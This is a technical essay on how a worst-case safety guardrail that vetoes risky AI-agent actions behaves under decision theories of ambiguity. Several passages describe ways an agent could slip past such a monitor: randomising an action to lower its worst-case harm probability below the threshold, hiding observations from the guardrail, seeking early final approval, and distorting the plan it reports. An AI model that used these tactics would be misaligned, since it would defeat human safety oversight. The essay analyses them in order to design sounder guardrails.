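A fixed threshold does not change with the unit. Suppose the highest harm probability is 0.02 for cooling the reactor and 0.60 for raising its temperature, so the guardrail allows the first and vetoes the second. If each action is mixed with a 95% chance of a harmless outcome, these probabilities fall to 0.001 and 0.03, and the guardrail allows both, although maxmin still ranks cooling higher. An averaging veto fails in the same way, because the same mixing lowers an average harm probability of 0.60 to 0.03, so the failure does not come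 from using the worst case.

The veto does satisfy uncertainty aversion. Under each theory, the harm probability of a mixture lies between those of its parts, so a mixture of two allowed actions is always allowed. A coin toss between two vetoed actions may even be allowed if they are dangerous under different theories.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar loophole in pass-or-fail rules for companies that sell AI models. It proves that a regulator can exclude every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists, which fail a model if it fails any one test, usually break this condition because a company may pass by switching at random between two models that fail different tests. The worst-case veto works like a checklist with one test for each credible theory.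 An averaging veto has a single test, and a mixture of two actions that fail it also fails.

Singh and colleagues note that a regulator can close the loophole by also banning the mixtures, but that this excludes some compliant companies. Similarly, the guardrail could veto any action for which the sum of the harm probabilities under the credible theories exceeds C. With three theories and C = 0.05, it would then block an action with a harm probability of 0.02 under each theory, even though that risk is well below C under all three.

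### Two closer relatives

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule that forms its set much as the guardrail does. The decision maker judges how reliable each probability distribution is, discards those below a chosen level, and applies maxmin to the rest. A higher level means a greater *epistemic risk*, the risk of discarding the correct distribution. The guardrail's cut-off α corresponds to this level, and the theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the epistemic risk.

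The rules differ in how they use the set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, so they always reach a decision. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is closer to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule than the guardrail is, because it also picks the best worst case over a set of probable theories.

A decision rule can also discount unreliable distributions by degree, in addition to using a sharp cut-off. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a rule by Chateauneuf and Faro that also divides each distribution's expected utility by the decision maker's confidence in it before taking the minimum, so distributions with low confidence seldom determine the outcome. For the reactor, let utility be the probability of no harm, and let confidence be a theory's posterior divided by that of the top theory. The three scores are then 0.999, 9.8 and 36, so the first theory sets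 the minimum and the third has no influence. At least with these numbers, this rule removes the caution that a worst-case guardrail is supposed to provide.

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the assumption that a decision maker can compare every pair of options. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in her set. If the ranking differs between distributions, she has no preference, and she keeps the status quo until some alternative is better under all of them. Gilboa and Marinacci find this a reasonable description, particularly of organisations, but add that many theorists consider it less than rational.

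Like Bewley's rule, the worst-case veto requires unanimity, since an action passes only if its probability of harm is at most C under every credible theory. But the veto compares that probability with a fixed threshold, whereas Bewley's rule compares each option with the status quo. Bewley's rule could therefore accept a dangerous action if doing nothing were worse under every theory.

*CIVeX* (2026) applies a unanimity rule to AI agents that do jobs such as restarting a service or migrating a database. Its verifier tests each action under several causal graphs, which are hypotheses about what affects what, and allows the action only if the lower confidence bound on its effect is at least zero under every graph. As in Bewley's rule, benefits count. If the true graph is among the candidates, adding more candidates cannot raise the chance of approving a harmful action, because the action must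 still pass the test under the true graph. With ten candidates and a 5% limit on errors, a rule that allowed an action that passed under any one graph would have to limit each test's error rate to 0.5%.

Maxmin and Bewley's rule approve the same actions when the alternative is a lottery with known odds. Under both, an action is at least as good as the lottery exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the lottery's under every distribution. If it is higher under some distributions and lower under others, maxmin prefers the lottery, whereas Bewley's decision maker has no preference and keeps the lottery if it is the status quo. The veto in effect compares every action with a lottery whose probability of harm is known to be C. An approval is therefore consistent with both rules, and so is a veto if the lottery counts as the status quo.

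Maxmin settles every such disagreement in favour of the known odds. Nehring (2009) notes in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that Gilboa and colleagues derived maxmin using an axiom they call *Caution*, which requires the decision maker to choose a sure option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is unanimously at least as good. The guardrail sets the same burden of proof. It treats an action that is dangerous under every theory the same way as the temperature increase, on which the theories differ.

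A guardrail could keep these two cases apart. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests replacing a single estimate of harm with a set, so that a guardrail could deploy an output, abstain or defer. For example, it could deploy if the upper probability of harm is at most C, abstain if the lower probability is above C, and otherwise ask a human. The temperature increase, with a range from 0.001 to 0.60, would go to the human.

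### Belief and taste in the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of distributions from a person's preferences, so the set need not match what the person believes. Gilboa and Marinacci describe someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of 0.5. She may know that the coin is fair, or she may know nothing about it and not be bothered by her ignorance. They conclude that information and attitude are "inextricably intertwined" in the set.

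Nehring argues that the set can exaggerate or understate the ambiguity in a person's beliefs. Ellsberg's urn shows how it can understate the ambiguity. Suppose one player thinks the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. She values each bet by giving a weight of 0.75 to its lowest chance of winning and 0.25 to its highest. Black is then worth 1/6 to her, and red-or-yellow is worth 1/2. A second player follows maxmin and thinks the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls. He values both bets the same as she does, and they would agree on every other bet on the draw. Choices alone therefore can't show whether a person has wide uncertainty and mild pessimism or narrower uncertainty and complete pessimism.

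The guardrail's set is easier to interpret because the designer calculates it from the posteriors and α. Anyone can examine the posteriors separately from the verdict. The designer's taste still affects the set through α, which depends on how large a chance of error the designer will accept. The designer's caution could also influence the priors unnoticed.

Separating belief from taste also helps answer the complaint that worst-case rules are paranoid. Nehring points out that evaluating an option by its worst distribution doesn't imply believing in that distribution. Likewise, vetoing the temperature increase doesn't imply a forecast that it would cause harm with probability 0.60. Nehring still thinks maxmin deserves criticism for its choices, because it puts all the weight on one of many reasonable views.

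### How counting theories changes the verdict

Listing a distribution twice doesn't affect a maxmin decision, because the set of distributions stays the same, but it can affect a guardrail with a posterior cut-off.

With α at 0.005, the third reactor theory is in the credible set and forces a veto. Suppose the theory is that there is a hot spot, with no location specified, and a designer replaces it with three equally likely variants that put the hot spot at the top, middle and bottom. All three fit the readings equally well and give the temperature increase a harm probability of 0.60. Each has a posterior of about 0.0033. The first variant on the list needs a posterior of 0.005 × 0.9933, or about 0.0050, to stay in the set, so it drops out, and so do the other two. The highest harm probability left in the set is 0.02, and the guardrail allows the increase. The average harm probability is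 still 0.0087, because three contributions of 0.0020 have replaced one of 0.0060.

Splitting can also turn approval into a veto. With α at 0.05, the guardrail originally allows the increase. Dividing the *first* theory into 100 equal variants, each with a posterior of 0.009, puts the second theory at the top of the list with 0.09 and the third next with 0.01. The running total is then only 0.10, so the third theory needs a posterior of just 0.005 to enter the set, which it exceeds. In both cases the verdict changes although nobody has learned anything about the reactor.

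Bengio and colleagues' general rule explicitly allows duplicate theories, and their bandit can produce them. Two lists of rewarded features make identical predictions if they differ only in a feature that no arm has.

The theorem still holds after a split, but the guarantee is weaker because each hot-spot variant has a prior of 1/9 instead of 1/3. If one of the variants is the true theory, an α of 0.005 now guarantees about 95.5% instead of 98.5%. A designer who wants the original guarantee has to cut α to about 0.0017, which brings the variants back into the set and restores the veto. The guarantee from a given α therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the theories.

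Cohen and Hutter's method of adding theories until they cover a fixed share of the posterior works better in this example. If the share is 99.5%, the set must include two of the three variants, and a worst-case veto based on that set would still block the increase.

### Three possible sources of trouble

Apart from this sensitivity to counting, three features of the guardrail could cause it to behave badly: it uses the highest harm probability, it compares that probability with a fixed threshold, and it reviews actions one at a time. Changing one feature at a time helps to find the cause. An averaging veto keeps the threshold and the separate reviews but drops the worst case, so the worst case can't be the source of any fault the two vetoes share. Maxmin keeps the worst case but has no threshold. Comparing the guardrail with one that approves or rejects whole plans would show how much depends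 on reviewing each action separately.

Separate reviews can lead to a worse choice even without a threshold or a strict worst-case rule. Nehring imagines Blaise, who is choosing between a secular life and one of many rival faiths. If a god exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11, and a secular life −10. If there is no god, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Suppose Blaise values each option at the midpoint between its best and worst outcomes. Every faith then scores −1 and a secular life −5, so each faith looks better when he considers it alone. But he has no reason to favour any one faith. If he picks one of 40 at random, his expected utility is −10.5 if one of their gods exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than a secular life in both cases.

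## Dynamic inconsistency: approving a plan and later vetoing its steps

A guardrail may have to evaluate the same action twice, first as part of a plan and again just before the agent carries it out, and new readings may arrive in between. If it approves the plan and then blocks one of the steps, the agent has to stop partway. In a chemical plant, a half-finished procedure can be more dangerous than one that was never started.

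Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* defines two conditions by which decision theorists judge behaviour over time. A person is *dynamically consistent* if, at every later point, she is willing to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. She satisfies *consequentialism* if her choice at each point depends only on what can still happen, not on events that did not occur or payoffs she can no longer receive. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule meets both.

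The worst-case veto satisfies consequentialism because it depends only on the proposed action and the current posteriors. It is not dynamically consistent, and the inconsistency can be extreme.

### A plan that fails whatever the agent observes

Suppose the plant has two identical feed lines, and one contains a residue that can cause an accident. Let G be the condition that the residue is in the left line. Two theories each have a posterior of 0.5. G has probability 0.9 under the "left" theory and 0.1 under the "right" theory. To spread the wear, the agent plans to toss a fair coin, with result S, and run the next batch through the line it picks. If that line contains the residue, so that S matches G, the batch causes an accident with probability 0.1. Otherwise it does no harm.

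| | Harm under the left theory | Harm under the right theory | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the toss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| after S = left | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| after S = right | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Before the toss, both theories give the plan the same risk, because a fair coin has a 50% chance of picking the line with the residue, whichever line that is. After the toss, the batch's line is known, and the theories give different risks. With C at 0.06, the worst-case veto approves the plan and then blocks the batch whichever line the coin picks. An averaging veto allows the batch both before and after the toss, because the toss gives no evidence about which theory is true, so the posteriors stay at 0.5 and the average risk stays at 0.05.

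Statisticians call this widening of the range *dilation*. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) notes that conditioning can make imprecise probabilities "uniformly more imprecise". Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) derived conditions for dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. In the example, S is independent of G under each theory, but not of whether S and G match. A left result makes a match likely under one theory and unlikely under the other.

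Dilation on its own may be harmless. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls it quite reasonable in some cases and attributes the odd behaviour to combining it with a worst-case rule. The feed lines example fits that diagnosis. Maxmin expected utility has no threshold, yet it produces the same reversal if an accident has a utility of −1 and the alternative to running the batch is a certain loss of 0.06. It ranks the plan higher before the toss (−0.05 against −0.06) and the certain loss higher afterwards (−0.06 against −0.09). The ranking reverses because the worst theory changes with S. The rule uses the left theory's figure after a left result and the right theory's figure after a right result, although no single theory gives both figures.

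This cannot happen with an average, because the average before an observation equals the sum of the averages after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. The later averages therefore cannot all be higher than the earlier one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) makes the general point that this kind of inconsistency cannot arise when a single distribution represents the uncertainty.

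A fixed threshold can still cause a milder reversal. Suppose only the left theory remains, and the harm probability is 0.05 before the toss, 0.09 after a left result and 0.01 after a right result. Every version of the guardrail then approves the plan but blocks the batch after a left result. This is less troubling because the agent could have proposed a better plan, which is to run the batch only if the coin picks the right line. An averaging veto therefore avoids only the extreme failure, in which every possible observation leads to a veto.

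The worst-case veto can approve a plan and later block its action, but it won't reject a plan if it would allow the action after every possible observation, provided the credible set stays the same. This is because, under each theory, the plan's probability of harm is an average of its probabilities of harm after those observations.

### Why the two conditions conflict

The conflict in the feed-lines case also arises with Ellsberg's urn, under every rule that yields the usual choices. Only the share of red balls in the urn is known. Someone draws a ball and tells the player whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or black. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the game and $100 in another.

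Under the usual choices, she plans to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays $100. Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the two versions are identical, since she gets $100 for naming the right colour and nothing otherwise. Consequentialism then requires her to make the same bet in both versions, but dynamic consistency requires her to follow her original plans and bet differently.

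If she follows maxmin and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, her lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with a bet on red and 0 with a bet on black. So she bets on red in both versions, abandoning her plan in the version where yellow pays.

Siniscalchi explains why a cleverer rule would not avoid the problem. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with the usual way of updating, and the usual ambiguity-averse choices violate the sure-thing principle. A theorist can therefore have any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, but not all three.

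### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein turned this conflict into an argument against ambiguity aversion itself in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). Going by Siniscalchi's account of it, the argument has four premises:

1. A preference is rational if the person who has it would not be ashamed of it after thinking it over.
2. A theory of choice has to give sensible advice when information arrives between one decision and the next, as well as for single decisions.
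3. Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism once information arrives in stages.
4. Giving up either one leads to behaviour that a thoughtful person would be ashamed of.

They conclude that she should regard the original choices on the urn as absurd and embarrassing.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise, which is defended by examining the ways a person might cope with dynamic inconsistency. A naive person doesn't foresee that she will drop her plans, and can end up with something worse than an option she had all along. A sophisticated person foresees the problem and may turn down free information to avoid it. A third kind of person sticks to her plans by letting the past affect her beliefs, but she faces a problem about sunk costs. Suppose she can pay a fee to improve the payoff if a ball is yellow, and later, if it is not yellow,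 she bets on one of the other colours. If the fee is 3, she pays it and then bets on a colour whose share is unknown. If the fee is high enough, she doesn't pay and bets on the colour whose share she knows. Her bet therefore depends on the size of the fee, even though in both cases she has already decided whether to pay it and has learned the same thing about the ball.

Siniscalchi agrees with the critics about the naive person. On the rest, he thinks they are reporting their own tastes, since someone who has reflected on her preferences and kept them has already passed the test in the first premise. He explains the refusal of information as a wish for commitment. The critics had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is fighting a physical craving, whereas a model of ambiguity is a mental construct that a person can change if she dislikes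 the choices it leads to.

Mukerji gave a more practical reply in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* (2009), arguing that many of the objections do not apply to quite a few of the newer models, presumably including the recursive smooth-ambiguity model he had helped develop. He also thought the critics relied too heavily on Ellsberg's examples, which are not the best setting for seeing why a reasonable person might be wary of ambiguity. In their rejoinder, Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledged that the ambiguity literature had exposed a real weakness in Bayesian theory, which does not tell people how to form reasonable beliefs, but they did not accept the literature's remedy.

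The critics' point about changing the model is stronger for a guardrail than for people, because a guardrail has no cravings and its designers can replace the rule whenever they dislike what it does. Mukerji's point also applies, since rival theories of a plant usually lack the urn's symmetry. The fourth premise then becomes an engineering question about how much damage each way of handling the inconsistency does.

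### Plans cover only what the planner foresees

Hill (2020) rejects the third premise in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, arguing that the usual proof assumes too much about what the person expects to learn.

Hill's example is an investor considering a start-up that is testing a drug. She knows that the chance of regular performance is 1/3, but not how the rest divides between good and bad, so her problem has the same structure as the urn. If she is certain that the company will report whether the performance is bad, and nothing else, her plan for the case "not bad" has to match what she will want when she hears that report. But if she thinks the company could also say nothing, that plan covers two cases, and she can prefer one investment after hearing "not bad" and another after hearing nothing. Her initial preference matches one of the two, so she has not gone back on her plan. Hill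 proves that whenever a person considers more than one report possible, some ambiguity-averse preference is consistent with all of them.

His construction gives definite numbers for the feed lines. Suppose the guardrail will learn the result of the toss before the batch with probability *q*, and otherwise has to decide without it. The highest harm probability is 0.09 with the result and 0.05 without it, so the plan gets

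0.09*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.04*q*.

This is at most 0.06 when *q* is at most 0.25. A guardrail with a one-in-five chance of seeing the result can therefore approve the plan. If the result then appears and the guardrail blocks the batch, Hill would not call it inconsistent.

This may make consistency too easy to claim for a person, since nobody can see which reports the person had in mind. The problem is smaller for a guardrail, because engineers can look up which readings were expected.

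Often, the guardrail would already have accounted for the reading it got. Hill proves that if a consistent person knows what kind of report she will receive, her set of distributions must be *rectangular*, and no rectangular set produces the usual choices on the urn. His argument therefore excuses a guardrail's inconsistency when the reading was unexpected. When the coin toss is part of the plan, the argument leads to the repair that economists use most.

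### Rectangular sets: vetoing from the start

A set of distributions is rectangular if its members can exchange parts. For an observation with two possible results, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write every member as

*a* × P₁ + (1 − *a*) × P₂,

where *a* is the probability of the first result, P₁ is a distribution that applies after it, and P₂ is one that applies after the second result. The set must contain every combination of an allowed *a*, an allowed P₁ and an allowed P₂, including combinations whose parts come from different theories. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, proved that people who follow maxmin at every point are dynamically consistent exactly when their set is rectangular and they update each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

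The two theories of the feed lines do not form a rectangular set. Completing it adds two more.

| Theory | Chance of a match after S = left | Chance of a match after S = right | Harm probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| added | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| added | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The highest harm probability is now 0.09 both before and after the toss, so the guardrail vetoes the plan at once and never reverses its decision. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that the same completion restores dynamic consistency to maxmin in general.

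The theory responsible for the veto is hard to believe because it implies that the residue is usually in whichever line the coin picks, even though a coin toss can't detect residue. Both original theories rule this out. Epstein and Schneider reply that the enlarged set represents a person's preferences and is distinct from the set of laws she considers possible, because it also reflects her reasoning backward from later choices to earlier ones.

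*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* describes a game in which an agent bets against a bookie who picks the distribution from a known set. In the feed-line example, a bookie who must pick before the observation gets at most 0.05, since both theories give that figure. If he can wait until after the toss, he picks the worse theory for each outcome and gets 0.09. Using a rectangular set amounts to planning for the bookie who waits. But the residue was in one of the lines before the coin toss and doesn't move afterwards, so the real plant is more like the game in which the bookie must pick first.

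The excess caution can grow with the length of a plan. Suppose one theory assigns a harm probability of 0.04 to the first step of a two-step plan and zero to the second, and another theory does the reverse. The whole plan has a harm probability of 0.04 under each theory, so the ordinary worst-case veto with C at 0.06 approves the plan and both steps. A rectangular set adds a theory that assigns 0.04 to both steps, for a total of 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. The guardrail then vetoes the plan, although with the original two theories it would have approved the plan and carried it out without any reversal. With ten steps and ten theories that each assign 0.04 to a different step, the total under the rectangular set reaches about 0.34.

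Epstein and Schneider acknowledge a similar drawback in the urn example. A player who thinks that between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black values black-or-yellow at 2/3 and red-or-yellow at 1/2, so she has the usual preference for black-or-yellow. If she will learn partway through whether the ball is yellow, the rectangular version of her set of probabilities lowers black-or-yellow to 4/9 and leaves red-or-yellow at 1/2, so she prefers red-or-yellow instead. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings with ambiguity but natural in many economic models, where people think about uncertainty one period at a time.

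To use this repair, a guardrail needs a timetable of what it will observe and when. If the result of the toss stayed hidden until the batch had finished, the original two theories would be enough and the plan would pass at 0.05. The guardrail can start from the last step, find the highest harm probability there for each possible history, and work back. This avoids listing the added theories, which would soon become impossible, but it is still a large calculation for a plant with hundreds of sensors. Adding theories does not weaken the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues, because it cannot lower the highest harm probability.

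### Keeping the approval

The opposite repair is to make the guardrail keep its original judgment of the plan. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) require that if a person chose a plan as the best one available, then after she learns that some event has occurred, it must still be the best of the available plans that differ from it only within that event. She meets this requirement by applying Bayes' rule to some of her probability distributions and discarding the others. Which ones she discards depends on the plan and on the alternatives she had.

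Hanany and Klibanoff's urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow, and the person puts the chance of red between 1/4 and 5/12. If she hears that the ball is not yellow and updates every probability in that range, the chance of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. To stick to her plans, she has to keep only values of at least 1/2 in the version where yellow pays nothing, and only values of at most 1/2 in the version where it pays. An even chance would satisfy both, so they add a third option that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red. The chance of black now has to be at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when it pays. No single value satisfies both, so her beliefs about the ball have to depend on what she would have won if it had been yellow.

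Siniscalchi describes, step by step, a rule in this family that keeps as many distributions as it can. To apply it to the feed lines, we count a skipped batch as a harm probability of 0.06, the highest the guardrail tolerates. Mixtures of the two theories can give any probability *g* from 0.1 to 0.9 that the residue is in the left line. The original plan, running the batch whatever the coin shows, has a harm probability of 0.05 for every *g*. Running it only after a left result scores 0.03 + 0.05*g*, and running it only after a right result scores 0.03 + 0.05(1 − *g*). The original plan is therefore the best of these when *g* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

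Now suppose the coin picks the left line, which makes the probability of harm 0.1*g*. The highest probability among the mixtures that favoured the plan is 0.06. The rule keeps every mixture that gives 0.06 or less and discards the rest, including the left theory, which gives 0.09. The highest remaining probability does not exceed C, so the batch goes ahead. If the coin picks the right line, the rule discards the right theory instead.

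The guardrail stays consistent by ignoring whichever theory would now justify a veto, even though the coin provided no evidence against that theory. If the theory is true, the batch has a harm probability of 0.09, but the guardrail has certified it as at most 0.06. The figure of 0.05 for the whole plan still holds, but the guarantee for each separate step does not.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that they describe as easy to implement. The algorithms' inputs include the feasible options, the original plan, or both. A guardrail that reviews one proposed action at a time has neither, so it would need a trustworthy record of both from the agent, which may have reasons to distort it.

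Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, reaches a similar result without discarding anything. Each probability distribution in its set has a weight and a running sum. After an observation, the agent multiplies the weight by the observation's probability under that distribution, and adds to the sum the expected value, under the same distribution, of the branches that did not occur. The agent then compares its options by their worst total across the set.

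After a left result, the left theory's weight of 0.5 times its harm probability of 0.09 gives 0.045, and adding 0.005 carried over from the right branch brings the total to 0.05. The right theory has 0.005 plus 0.045 carried over, which is also 0.05. Both totals are the same as before the toss, so the batch goes ahead. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing what the agent would have done in a branch that nobody will ever observe.

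| Rule | Highest harm figure before the toss | Figure after the toss | Verdicts with C = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case veto | 0.05 | 0.09 | allow, then veto |
| with a rectangular set | 0.09 | 0.09 | veto both times |
| with plan-dependent updating | 0.05 | 0.06 | allow both times |
| with the infra-Bayesian update | 0.05 | 0.05 | allow both times |

Both ways of keeping the approval give up consequentialism, which can be dangerous for a guardrail with a fixed threshold. An agent can already get the temperature increase approved by making it depend on a random draw with a 5% chance, which lowers the highest harm probability from 0.60 to 0.03. If the draw comes up, an ordinary worst-case veto protects the plant by reversing its approval, because the highest harm probability is now 0.60. A guardrail that compared the infra-Bayesian total with C would still have 0.03 and would allow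 the increase. Neither method has this loophole when used as intended, to rank options, because leaving the temperature alone would have ranked higher from the start. A veto only sorts options into allowed and blocked, so it cannot rely on that protection.

### When the credible set changes

All of these repairs take the set of theories as given. A guardrail with a posterior cut-off also adds and drops theories as data arrive, which can cause reversals even if each theory's estimate of harm stays the same.

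Suppose the theory that the reactor has no hot spot has a posterior of 0.98, and under that theory raising the temperature has a 0.001 probability of causing harm. Two other theories, one placing a hot spot at the top and the other at the bottom, each have a posterior of 0.01, and under either one the probability of harm is 0.60. With α at 0.016, neither of these two theories is in the credible set, so the guardrail approves a plan to take one more reading and then raise the temperature. The reading will show whether the top or the bottom is slightly warmer. The two results are equally likely if there is no hot spot, but a hot spot would always make its own end read warmer.

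Whether the top or the bottom is warmer, the posterior of the matching theory doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, which is enough for it to enter the set. The highest harm probability in the set then rises from 0.001 to 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the increase. The average harm probability stays at about 0.013, because one theory with a posterior of 0.02 has replaced two with posteriors of 0.01.

The worst case and the cut-off together cause this reversal. Completing the set of consulted theories before the reading would not prevent it, because the set contains only one theory at that point. Freezing the set for the length of the plan would prevent it, but the guardrail could then miss a danger that new data had made credible. A smaller α would also work here, because it would include both hot-spot theories from the start. Like the rectangular repair, it would make the guardrail give the cautious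 verdict earlier.

### Whether a reversal is a fault

A guardrail should withdraw its approval of a plan if a sensor later reveals a leak. A sensible plan includes conditions for stopping, and an expected-utility maximiser would include them from the start. A later veto is suspicious when every possible observation leads to it, because the veto was already predictable when the guardrail approved the plan.

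Even then, it isn't obvious which of its two verdicts is mistaken. Imagine 1,000 plants with the feed-line problem, and suppose the left theory is correct. About 500 plants use the left line after the coin flip and have about 45 accidents, and the rest use the right line and have about 5. If the other theory is correct, the two accident figures swap. So half the batches have a harm probability of 0.09, although nobody knows which half, and the overall rate is 50 in 1,000 whichever theory is correct.

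If C limits the risk of each step, given everything known at the time, the later veto is right and the approval came too early. If C limits the rate of accidents across many plans, the approval was right, since the plan's risk is 0.05 under both theories, below the limit of 0.06, and blocking every batch loses the output for no reason. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers each action when the guardrail checks it, which fits the per-step limit, and on that reading the reversal is consistent with the guarantee.

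The usual argument that inconsistency is irrational is that it can be exploited. Savochkin and colleagues note that an inconsistent person is usually open to a "Dutch book", a series of trades that she accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose her money. A guardrail doesn't trade, but an agent seeking approval for its actions could exploit the inconsistency by asking for a final verdict on the batch before the toss, or by arranging for the guardrail not to see the result. Designers can prevent the first exploit by treating every approval of a plan as provisional and checking again at each step, which the worst-case veto already does.

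The remaining problem is that a plan stopped partway may already have created risk. Suppose the agent has to drain a cooling tank before the toss, and draining it has a 0.01 probability of causing harm. If the guardrail allows the draining and then blocks the batch, the plant has taken that risk for nothing. A guardrail could avoid this by predicting its own later verdicts. Siniscalchi favours a similar policy for people, in which a person picks the best plan among those she will actually follow. For the feed lines, the guardrail would predict a veto after either result and stop the agent before it drained the tank. It would reach the same verdict with a rectangular set, but here it doesn't need a theory in which the coin detects residue. If only a left result would lead to a veto, draining the tank might still be worth the risk. The guardrail would then have to weigh an interrupted plan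 against the chance of a finished one, which a rule that considers only the probability of harm cannot do.

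## Value of information: when learning more makes the rule do worse

In the feed-line example, the guardrail allows the batch if it doesn't receive the result of the coin toss that picks the line, and blocks the batch if it does. The toss provides no evidence about the residue, yet the guardrail blocks every batch once it has the result. Critics cite cases like this when they charge that people who follow ambiguity-averse rules refuse free information.

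The charge that learning more makes the rule do worse mixes three problems. A decision maker may refuse evidence she is offered, accept it and do worse as a result, or never get it because she avoids the actions that would produce it. A guardrail uses whatever readings arrive, so it doesn't refuse evidence, but the agent it checks may be able to influence which readings arrive. The other two problems can affect a guardrail directly.

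### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Evidence is free if getting it costs nothing and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A player can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. If she doesn't know which urn the coin picked, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so she takes it. If she can find out first, she bets only when the urn is X, and her expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

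The proof takes one line. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the possible results of looking, and let E[U(*a*)] be the expected utility of action *a*. Then

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) × maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ] ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) × E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ] = maxₐ E[U(*a*)].

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing without seeing it. The inequality holds because someone who sees the result can still pick the same action whatever it is. The equality holds because an action's expected utility before the evidence is the average of its expected utilities after it.

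The theorem is about what a player expects before looking, so a particular result can still lower her expectation. If she learns that the urn is Y, she expects 0 instead of 1. The proof also assumes that she is certain she will update by Bayes' rule. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that without this certainty, rationality can require someone to reject free and relevant evidence. This could matter for a guardrail that uses a neural network to approximate the posteriors.

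Maxmin violates a different premise, that the decision maker uses one probability distribution throughout. The equality in the proof holds for each distribution in her set, but it can fail for the minimum over the set because the worst distribution can change with the result, as it does with the feed lines. After seeing the result, she may choose an action that she would have rejected beforehand.

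### Paying to avoid evidence

Bradley and Steele then change the example so that the player doesn't know how the colours are divided between X and Y, though there are still ten black and ten white marbles, ten to an urn. The coin makes the chance of black exactly 0.5 whatever the division, so the bet is still worth 1 under every distribution in her set. Once she learns which urn was chosen, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A maxmin player therefore declines it, whichever urn it is. If she foresees this, she values learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so she would pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant.

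This problem has the same structure as the feed lines, with a bet in place of a batch. Bradley and Steele credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with a similar problem from 2008. Grünwald and Halpern had already argued in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information, because that avoids dilation.

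The refusal is strange because no single distribution in the set supports it. Bradley and Steele imagine a committee in which Mrs. Black believes that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White believes that they are all in Y. If either were in charge, that member would value learning the urn at 1.5. But both know that the committee judges each bet by its most pessimistic member, so it will decline after either result. They agree that the committee is better off not learning the urn, but only because of how it would use the evidence.

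Bradley and Steele propose a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better under every distribution. After learning which urn is used, Mrs. Black may either bet or decline. She can't predict which she will do, so she values learning at anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. That range includes the value of not learning, so neither choice is clearly better. The rule therefore lets her pay to avoid evidence but never requires her to. Bradley and Steele accept this, citing earlier work showing that no other rule does better.

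A guardrail can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to either allow or veto the batch. The status-quo clause in Bewley's rule also rules this out. If not betting is the status quo, the player declines after either result, so paying not to learn the result has a higher expected value under every distribution in her set.

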